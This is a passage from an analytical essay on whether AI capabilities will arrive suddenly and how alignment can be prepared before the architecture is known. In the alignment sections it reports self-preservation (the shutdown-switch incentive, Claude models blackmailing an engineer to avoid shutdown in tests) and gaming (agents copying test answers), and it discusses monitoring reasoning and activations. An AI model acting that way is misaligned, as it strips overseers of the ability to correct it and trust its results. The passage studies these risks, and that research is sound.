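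Direct knowledge of a mechanism should outweigh a base rate, and some people who expect a sudden AGI therefore reject base rates altogether. A physicist who knew how much energy a splitting nucleus releases could have estimated the power of the first atomic bomb far better than a historian with a complete record of gunpowder. They argue that what the first AGI can do will likewise depend on how intelligence works, so the sizes of ships and bridges are irrelevant. But nobody has yet made the equivalent measurement for intelligence. The human brain shows that a very capable learner is possible, much as the energy in uranium showed that a very powerful explosive was possible, but it doesn't show how capable the first working imitation will be. Jet engines, for example, could always have driven a car far faster than pistons could, but the first jet cars to take the land speed record beat it by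 only a little.

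## Whether AI itself has advanced in sudden jumps

Like the histories of ships and explosives, AI's history can be checked for sudden jumps. It includes a change of architecture whose effect researchers can still measure. Until 2017, most neural networks that handled text were LSTMs, which read one token at a time. The transformer replaced them within a few years. If new architectures tend to cause sudden jumps in AI, the transformer should have caused one.

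### How much compute the transformer saved

Researchers often measure an improvement in methods by how much training compute it saves. If a new design needs a tenth of the compute to do as well as the old one, the gain is tenfold. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods for training language models brought about a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced that progress. They took a small modern transformer, swapped out one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would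 have given 21.7. Adding other people's estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

Most of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM appeared as the models got bigger. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach the modest accuracy of the first experiments, and 29 times as much to reach a higher accuracy. Extending the two curves gave a ratio of 77 at a typical leading model's compute budget in 2017. At a 2023 budget of about 10²² FLOP, even an early transformer without the later refinements was an estimated 352 times more efficient than an LSTM.

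They found one other improvement that depends on scale. In 2020 OpenAI researchers had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla project showed in 2022 that the amount of training data should grow just as fast. By 2023, the correction was worth a factor of 3.7, and everything else put together was worth 2.6:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The transformer accounts for 72 percent of this total on a logarithmic scale, which is suitable because the gains multiply. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been more "punctuated" than the smooth exponential suggests, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture.

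The total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The first version of the paper accounted for nearly the whole 22,000, so the revision cut the total severalfold. The total also rests on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI calls it heroic to extend such curves over five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also suspects that better training data explains much of the progress, partly because models kept improving in a year when training compute hardly grew.

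### An advantage that grows with scale

A scale-dependent improvement can look trivial when somebody first tests it. Suppose a new design has a 1.5-fold advantage over the old one in a toy experiment of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and that this advantage doubles whenever the budget rises tenfold:

| Compute the old design uses | Advantage of the new design | Compute the new design needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
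| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 1.5 | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 12 | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10²² FLOP | 192 | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,072 | 3 × 10²² |

This doubling comes from a small difference in how fast the two designs improve. Prediction error has a floor that no model can get below. The old design's error above that floor falls roughly in proportion to 1/Cᵃ, where C is training compute, and the new design's falls roughly in proportion to 1/Cᵇ, so the new design's advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for transformers. A rival with an exponent of 0.065 would fall behind at the rate in the table, since 1 − 0.065/0.093 ≈ 0.30 and 10^0.30 ≈ 2.

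A researcher who could afford only the compute in the first row would probably see the new design as just another small tweak. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a design might do worse than the old one on small budgets and better on large ones. Someone may therefore have already tried the next important architecture and discarded it. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes similarly argues that the Chinchilla correction took until 2022 because the mistake cost little until training runs became huge, and finding it meant paying for many large runs.

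Scale-dependence also distorts the yearly trend. The training budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, and at that pace the advantage in the table grows about 1.5-fold a year without any new inventions. A forecaster who compares each year's transformer with an old LSTM will therefore see algorithms improving exponentially, even though a comparison with an ordinary transformer trained on the same budget may show no improvement.

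### Two readings of the transformer's history

Byrnes thinks this history supports a sudden takeoff. He describes an old debate about how quickly machine learning methods become efficient. One school holds that researchers soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other holds that they face a huge collection of possible improvements, which takes thousands of person-years to work through and adds up to orders of magnitude. He estimates that since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and the right settings for it, better learning algorithms have made LLMs less than ten times more efficient. If so, the first school is right about LLMs. If it is also right about the next paradigm, whoever finds that paradigm won't have to spend a decade making it efficient.

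He calls this analogy fairly weak evidence and says he has no experience training LLMs. He thinks the case is even stronger for the next paradigm, which he expects to need no human training data and little compute.

His estimate covers only part of what people had to do to make transformers useful. He checks it against nanochat, a small open project that in early 2026 matched OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 for $73 instead of about $43,000. He suggests how the saving of roughly 600-fold might break down:

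- cheaper hardware: 6
- better learning algorithms: 5
- software better fitted to the chips: 2.5
- better data: 8

By this breakdown, the learning algorithm contributed less than either data or hardware. Byrnes also leaves out the methods that let models handle long texts and the training that turned them into assistants and reasoners, because he can't express these as compute savings. Thousands of people spent several years developing them. The first school of thought he describes may be right about efficiency even though a new paradigm takes a long time to become useful.

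The same numbers also support a gradual arrival. Nobody could have had the 352-fold advantage in 2017, because nobody was training on the budgets of 2023. Developers gained it in steps as they built bigger data centres, and each step produced a model that the public could try. The transformer was also less of a leap than its reputation suggests, because attention, its central idea, was already three years old and had improved machine translation. Gundlach and colleagues add that scale-dependent improvements benefit rich developers most, so a small team with ten chips would gain less from them.

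But the successive gains would come much faster now because of the hardware overhang. If a company discovered the design in the table today, it could go from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁶ FLOP in perhaps a year, the time its engineers would need to adapt the software and finish the runs. The design's advantage would rise from 12-fold to about 3,000-fold, which is about seven years of progress at the threefold yearly gain that Alexander reports for recent LLM algorithms. The company would presumably try medium-sized runs first and see the steep curve, so its staff would have some months' notice, but outsiders might have none.

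A jump of this kind would happen inside one of the largest AI companies. Byrnes's basement scenario requires a design that, unlike the transformer, already works extremely well on a small budget.

### The acceleration with reasoning models

LLMs have kept the transformer since then, but their training has changed. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change of pace in four measures:

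- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale
- METR's time horizon, meaning how long a software task takes a human expert if a model succeeds at it half the time
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index from WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to write working code for an unusual machine learning problem, without outside tools

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest-growing was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and earlier models. Epoch AI compared the curves by repeatedly fitting them to the data up to a given date and checking their predictions for the next six months.

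On the first three measures, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration.

A later update by Epoch AI, with data up to September 2026, allows an estimate of how big the jump was. On the day o1-mini came out, the older line stood at 132.6 on the ECI and the newer one at 137.3. The older line had been rising by 6.4 points a year, so

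(137.3 − 132.6) ÷ 6.4 ≈ 0.7 years

The jump equaled about nine months of earlier progress, far too little for AI Impacts to have counted it. It is also uncertain, because o1-mini's score could plausibly have been as low as 133. The change in slope mattered more. The newer line rises by 14 points a year, and within two years the faster pace had added about three times as many points as the jump.

Epoch AI is cautious about what caused the acceleration because, within a few months, developers had begun to use more reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning, and spend more compute on each answer. The data can't separate the effects of these changes. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well as the two lines, which makes the future growth rate hard to estimate. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check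 the answers and reinforcement learning works best. WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before the reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change in trend.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought the extra reinforcement learning might let models complete eight-hour tasks by August 2025, but it didn't. METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, faster than the longer-run rate of about every 210 days, but he saw no very large jumps.

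### The trend in late 2026

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model had the highest ECI score, 166, when it was released in September 2026. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, gave a score between 165 and 166 for the fortnight of its release. On another general index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the model only tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, though at about 40 percent of the cost. OpenAI called it "a new generation of intelligence", but its scores on both indices seem to continue the existing trend.

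METR's time horizon has also kept to its faster trend. METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, written after a revision in January 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, brought METR's measurements up to date. By then, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. That is again tenfold a year:

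2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

Even steady exponential growth can surprise forecasters. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She had started from five hours and given a lot of weight to the older, slower trend. Tenfold growth from five hours would give 50 hours by the following November, which is close to a working week.

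These figures are approximate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that the method of estimating human times hardly affects the doubling time, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3. Progress is also slower outside the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at 80 percent success, benchmark trends imply tasks 33 times as long as those models actually complete inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those they complete inside Google. In a test described in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

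The clearest sign of a further change of pace comes from one company. METR estimates that Anthropic has been progressing at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and thinks they fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Outsiders can't easily choose between these accounts because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

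Part of the speed-up may be Anthropic catching up with its rivals. In Epoch AI's data, the company's best score rose from 147 in September 2025 to 162 in June 2026, or about 22 points a year. The best score from any company rose about 15 points a year over roughly the same period. One company's progress can therefore speed up considerably while the best score overall keeps rising at close to its earlier rate.

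GPT-6 Astra's overall score was on trend, but one of its abilities jumped ahead. Most models do far worse when they have to answer without writing out their reasoning. Forecasters extrapolating from data up to April 2026 expected the time horizon for such answers to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model at probably 15 to 40 minutes already, about three years ahead of that forecast. The tests were nearly too easy for the model, however, and its time horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The gain was largest on puzzles that require many steps in sequence, and either a new design or better training could have produced it.

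### Emergent abilities and scoring rules

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such leaps are real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply.

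Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rules had created many of the jumps. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the apparent jumps appeared under one of two harsh rules that gave no credit for a nearly right answer. When the researchers scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, its performance improved gradually. They also made image-recognition networks show "emergent" abilities by scoring them harshly.

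A task with ten steps shows how this happens. Suppose a single mistake spoils the result, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes the task with probability p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right out of ten | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
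| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The same models' scores rise steadily if a tester gives credit for each step, but if only finished tasks count, the first three models look useless and then scores rise rapidly.

All-or-nothing scoring is often what matters in practice. A company that needs working software gains little from a program with three fatal errors, so its demand for AI could rise abruptly even while the models improve smoothly. But anyone measuring the separate steps would have seen the rise coming. Schaeffer and his co-authors therefore explained much of what seemed mysterious about emergent abilities, though the abilities remain just as important.

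Later work shows that scoring rules don't explain every apparent jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained the same small networks many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, a network either learned the general method or failed, with little in between. The share of networks that succeeded changed gradually with size, but somebody who trained only one network of each size could see a sudden breakthrough. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Nicholas Lourie and colleagues, reviewed published results and found that scores on particular tasks followed a predictable curve in only 39 percent of cases.

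METR's time horizon has a similar problem with its units. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A slight improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes far more improvement. The acceleration after 2024 is hard to explain this way, because leading models' time horizons were mostly above that range by then.

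In these studies, a model's general accuracy at predicting text is the easiest quantity to forecast. Developers can usually do so before a big training run, but they can't reliably say which abilities the finished model will have.

### Whether the mathematics of autumn 2026 was off trend

The LLM results that look most like a jump are proofs that settled open mathematical problems, which are an extreme case of all-or-nothing scoring. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that, in the equations of fluid flow, a smooth outside force can drive speeds to infinity. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

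The benchmarks show less of a jump. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematical part of the ECI, but that was only four points above its overall score, or between three and four months of progress at the recent pace. The tests may understate the jump, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems, so even a far better mathematician could hardly have scored much higher.

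OpenAI also spent an unusual amount of effort on a single question. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours come to 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the decisive idea and that they work independently. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

- with 100 agents: 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 percent
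- with 10,000 agents: 1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

Even if the ability of AI agents has grown smoothly, a developer can get a sudden result by running a hundred times as many of them. Each agent would be no more capable than before, and benchmark trends would not show when a developer was about to do this.

So the results were probably close to the trend in ability but far from what people expected. Even forecasters had thought the Riemann proof was many years away. They could see the models' scores, but nobody knew how to work out from a score which theorems a model could prove. They also had no earlier trend in Millennium problems solved by AI, because AI hadn't solved any. The same difficulty would affect warnings about AGI, because people could use a smooth index to see how fast models were improving but not to identify which further improvement would let an AI run a company.

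### From one paradigm to the next

The smooth record since 2018 consists of hundreds of models, nearly all of them transformers trained on human text. It is good evidence about what the next transformer will do, but weaker evidence about a change of paradigm, because people have measured very few of those.

Besides the transformer there are perhaps two good candidates. One is machine translation, where neural networks overtook the older systems within a couple of years of the first promising results in 2014. The other is image recognition. In the annual ImageNet contest, the best program's error rate was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut it to 15.3 percent. At the previous year's pace of 2.4 points, that makes a jump of

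(25.8 − 15.3) ÷ 2.4 − 1 ≈ 3.4 years

AI Impacts examined AlexNet and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. AlexNet would count as a jump under Greenblatt's standard of two years. The estimated size of the jump is rough because the earlier trend consists of only two contests.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude estimate from only three cases. If something has happened s times in n trials, and nothing else is known about how likely it is, the chance that it happens next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2). None of the three changes of method brought a ten-year jump, so the chance that the next one does is 1/5. One of them, AlexNet, brought a two-year jump, so the chance of another that size is 2/5. In other technologies, most new methods have started out close to the old ones, which is a reason to lower these estimates, but the chips already available for a new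 method are a reason to raise them.

All three changes were also smaller than the one Byrnes expects. AlexNet learned from labelled photographs, as its rivals did, and the transformer learned to predict the same text as the LSTM. A system that learned mainly by trial and error would change where the knowledge comes from as well as how the network is designed. There are hardly any examples of such a change in AI, gradual or sudden, outside programs that play games. Among those programs, AlphaGo Zero passed the best human players within days.

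## Preparing alignment before the architecture is known

Byrnes expects takeoff to last at most two years, so he concludes in *Foom & Doom 1* that researchers must work out alignment and safe testing procedures while the new paradigm still looks irrelevant, or even before it exists. But researchers can hardly design safeguards for a machine without knowing how it will learn. They also can't count on a warning that it's time to start, since no sign that AGI is near is likely to convince everybody.

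Discovering the architecture might not make alignment research much easier. Byrnes points out that if people learn how the new AI works, takeoff will become even faster and leave no time for research. If the discoverers keep the design secret, hardly anyone else can study how to align it.

Researchers have tried several ways to work on alignment without knowing AGI's architecture. Some look for theory that would hold for any agent, while others work on today's methods, which may be enough. Byrnes studies the brain because he thinks the next paradigm will resemble it. Others hope AI will do most of the alignment work when it is needed.

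### Theory for any agent

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) chose problems that they expected almost any sufficiently advanced AI to face. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where they worked, said it was focusing on formal theory because so little was known about how such systems would be designed.

Their model was the theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly by drawing a tree of every possible continuation and working backwards from the ends. No computer can do this in full, but programmers can use the idea to understand what their shortcuts are approximating. The idea has also lasted through changes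 of architecture. Deep Blue and AlphaZero both searched such trees, although Deep Blue judged positions by hand-written rules and AlphaZero by a neural network.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to solve problems such as the shutdown problem. Suppose an agent always does whatever it expects to bring the highest reward. It expects 10 from finishing its task and 0 if somebody presses its off switch, so it has a reason to disable the switch. If its designers offer it 12 for shutting down, it has a reason to press the switch itself. Stuart Armstrong proposed making the reward for shutting down equal to whatever the agent expects from carrying on, here 10. The agent then gains nothing by pressing the switch or blocking it. Soares and Fallenstein call this a partial solution. One weakness is that the agent also has no reason to keep the switch working.

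This reasoning applies to any architecture, as long as the finished system behaves like an agent that maximises an expected payoff. LLMs fit that description poorly, and nobody knows how to write a chosen payoff into one. Training only makes some kinds of behaviour more likely. The reasoning may suit Byrnes's brain-like AGI better, because he expects it to plan and to learn from reward, but researchers would still need to learn how to give it the right goals.

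Soares and Fallenstein admitted that early work might prove irrelevant, but thought making no preparations was a much bigger risk. Twelve years later, AI companies have taken some useful vocabulary from their agenda, such as "corrigible" for an AI that accepts correction, but few methods. MIRI itself now puts most of its effort into policy and public communication.

### Working on the methods we have

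Christiano argued in 2016 that AGI might not require any new ideas about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AGI and gave it a chance of more than 10 percent. Alignment researchers could start on it immediately, because they could already write the kind of program they would have to align. He expected other kinds of AGI to use many of the same techniques, so some of the work would be useful in any case. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work mattered about ten times as much if AGI came within 15 years, and AGI that came that soon was more likely to be prosaic.

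Christiano argued that alignment research can proceed without the details of the eventual design. Suppose each possible design needs a completely different solution, and the likeliest design has probability q. A researcher who bets on that design will be right with probability q, so knowing the design beforehand would make the work at most 1/q times as valuable. If q is 1/4, the work would be at most four times as valuable, so not knowing the design is a serious but tolerable handicap. But the argument works only if someone can describe the candidates, because researchers can't bet on an architecture that nobody has thought of, however likely it is that one exists.

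The history of human feedback supports Christiano's expectation that methods carry over. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which was better. A second network learned to predict the answers, and its predictions served as the reward. Five years later OpenAI used essentially the same method to make ChatGPT. It still worked after the architecture and task changed because it needs only a system that learns from reward and behaviour that people can judge. But people will find it harder to judge the behaviour of an AI much smarter than they are, and rewarding what looks good to them could teach it to deceive them.

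*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* is much more pessimistic, arguing that an AGI needn't think the way LLMs do or share their limitations. Its pessimism is too sweeping if applied to all current safety methods, because different methods depend on different features of LLMs.

### What would carry over

| Method | What it depends on | After a change of architecture |
|---|---|---|
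| Reading the system's written reasoning | The system reasons in human language | Probably lost |
| Training on written principles and stories | The system picks up behaviour by imitating text | Probably much weaker |
| Human feedback | The system learns from reward, and people can judge what it does | Usable |
| Inspecting a network's internal activity | The system is a neural network | Usable, but each detector needs retraining |
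| Tests in staged situations | The system behaves the same way after the test | Usable, but results go out of date |
| Isolating the system from the internet | The system can't break out or talk its way out | Usable up to some level of ability |

LLMs write out their reasoning in words because they learned from human text. A system that learned by trial and error might reason in a form that nobody could read. LLMs are already moving in this direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers may therefore lose the ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning, even if they never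 change the architecture.

This is one reason why Lindsey's team is working on ways to monitor a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. Any neural network has activations, so the general approach should carry over. But a detector trained to recognise deception in one network won't work on a very different one, and a system whose weights kept changing might constantly need new detectors.

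Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how neural networks work, but it now prioritizes research likely to help within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. These decisions are sensible if LLMs will soon become AGI. But if they don't, general tools for analyzing an unfamiliar network would be among the most useful things to have.

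Staged tests have a different weakness. Byrnes notes that a system that learns continually might not understand something during testing but work it out later. A developer could honestly report that the system was unable to do something dangerous, and the report might be wrong within a week.

Alignment training can fail to carry over even when the architecture stays the same. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the AI in the examples also explained its values, and to about 1 percent with a larger set of such examples,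 totalling about 85 million tokens.

Training on just 3 million tokens of a different kind worked equally well. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

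Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because nearly all of the safety training consisted of chat. That training was adequate until people began using the models as agents that operate software. This new use exposed the gap even though the architecture had not changed. Lindsey's update likewise reports that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

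Teaching a model reasons works better than teaching it actions, which is encouraging, but this may depend on imitation. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that in unfamiliar situations, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about treacherous machines. Training it on stories about well-behaved AIs changes what it falls back on. Such stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut one model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. But a brain-like AGI could read the same stories and understand what people wanted without wanting it too. Soares and Fallenstein compare this to people who learn that sex evolved for reproduction and still use contraception.

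### Studying the brain

Byrnes focuses on one possible alternative to LLMs, AGI that works like the brain. If the next paradigm is of this kind, people can learn something about it now by studying brains. He divides the brain into a part that learns, mainly the cortex, and a part that steers, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering part supplies innate drives, such as hunger and the desire for company, which act as rewards for the learning part. The designers of a brain-like AGI would have to write its drives themselves. Byrnes wants to know how human drives produce compassion, so that designers could write drives that have the same effect.

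This plan avoids much of the difficulty of not knowing the architecture, since he can study the drives while the cortex's algorithm is still unknown. His work may be useful even if he is wrong about the brain, because David Silver and Richard Sutton also want to build systems that learn from reward, and they would face the same question of what to reward. It would be less relevant to a system like François Chollet's, which is meant to solve problems by writing small programs.

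Nobody can test a set of drives on a brain-like AGI before one exists, and a toy version might be too weak to misbehave in the ways that matter. Human drives also don't reliably produce kind people, and a machine with such drives would develop in very different circumstances from a child's.

Studying the brain could also bring the dangerous discovery closer. Byrnes hopes that the researchers trying to work out the cortex's algorithm will keep failing, at least until there is a much better plan for making an AI built on it safe. Research on the drives seems less risky, because it reveals little about how to build a powerful learner.

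### Waiting until AI can help

The alignment work could be left to AI. Once the new architecture exists, nobody will have to guess what it is, and a company could assign thousands of AI systems to research how to align it.

Byrnes thinks that relying on AIs to solve alignment is close to hopeless if those AIs belong to the new paradigm. An AI that isn't aligned won't care about solving the problem. At best it will try to impress the people who judge its work, and people have often been impressed by alignment ideas that were wrong. At worst it will deceive them. He also expects that by the time such an AI can help with alignment, it will find inventing superintelligence much easier. That would take only a few more rounds of improvement, while alignment requires new concepts and the ability to foresee problems nobody has encountered.

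Soares and Fallenstein also warn against delegating a crucial task before understanding what is being asked for. Someone who knows probability theory can ask a machine for a better approximation of it, but someone who doesn't can only ask for "good ways" to revise beliefs and can't check the answer.

LLMs are a more promising source of help because they already exist and are better understood. Byrnes favours using them, although he expects them to remain ordinary productivity tools. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues that suggests LLMs can do more. Claude agents tried to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small models. For each failure, the agents searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model, tested it and tried again. They closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the model's score and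 a perfect one, depending on the failure. Their best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

On deception, Claude closed an average of 85 percent of the gap, while six experienced researchers closed 20 percent. These averages overstate Claude's advantage, because the researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Its best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

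In another part of the experiment, more relevant to a sudden takeoff, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that hadn't yet been through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours it tried over 50 solutions and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. If LLMs could do this for a new kind of AI, even a few months would be enough for a lot of alignment work.

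But Claude had benchmarks that measured each failure and a large literature. For sycophancy, 98 percent of its proposals used a single published technique. A new architecture would have neither benchmarks nor a literature unless people had prepared them in advance. Claude could also fail dozens of times and try again, while a failed attempt to align a system capable of escaping might leave no chance for another. Anthropic acknowledges that the failures it studied were narrow, that some problems may be too rare or too new to have benchmarks, and that nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

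Claude also cheated at times. A monitor, itself a Claude model, found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4 percent), such as copying test answers from a remote server. Anthropic believes the monitor caught most of the cheating because the agents still tend to reveal such attempts in their reasoning. Supervising AIs that do research in this way therefore depends on being able to read their reasoning, which is the safety method least likely to last.

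### Whether early work is wasted

Hanson has long argued that most work on a distant problem is wasted, because people will understand the problem far better when it is near. The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar point in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), calling the difficulty nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on a particular danger may find that it was the wrong danger, that the solution could not work, or that others would have solved it anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

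Ord still argued that some kinds of work are worth more if people do them early, such as correcting the direction of a whole field, gaining skills and recruiting others. An hour spent on recruitment might lead to a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so hiring more people at the last minute won't speed it up much. Ord was least sure about this point, since his examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. A commenter added that the easiest way to attract researchers is to do interesting research, so recruitment and research aren't really separate.

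Ord's earlier advice assumed plenty of time. The AI experts in the survey he cited gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he suggested spending about ten years, which have now passed, mainly on growth and direction. His March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* gives a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with about a one in five chance that it comes within five years. He still defends slow projects, because a book that takes five years to have any influence loses only about a fifth of its expected value to the risk of being too late. He also recommends relying less on approaches tailored to the details of today's world, which is good advice for anyone who expects a new architecture.

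*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives the best reply to Hanson. If AI arrives late, many other people will have worked on the problem by then, but if it arrives early, only the people working today can do anything about it. Their work might therefore do more good in the early case, even if that case is unlikely.

He assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. In that case, each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of success, so the value of one more unit of work is proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work that anyone will ever do on the problem in time. For AI that comes soon (within 20 years) compared with later (in the 50 years after that), the value of extra work is then in the ratio

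(ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (later total work ÷ soon total work)

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, and the medians gave

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

On these estimates, work on early AI seemed about three times as valuable as work on late AI, although early AI was less than a quarter as likely. Combining the lowest individual estimates gives a ratio of about 0.1, and combining the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work done now attracts more work later, and this made work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable.

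Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* applies similar reasoning to money and concludes that funders should probably spend more now. It mentions the FTX Foundation as an important funder. That foundation collapsed with its parent company in November 2022, which shows another danger of saving resources for later.

A sudden arrival needn't be early, but the same argument applies to it. If an unknown architecture appears in 2045 with little warning, there will have been no rush of worried researchers in the years before. Hanson's advice is reasonable if AI develops gradually, as he expects, because people will then have time to work on the problems they can see, but it gives no reason to neglect the case in which they don't have that time. Cotton-Barratt's second factor, the relevance of current work, does change. His colleagues thought that current work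 was more relevant to early AI, but it is probably less relevant to an AI whose design nobody knows.

### Dividing 100 researchers

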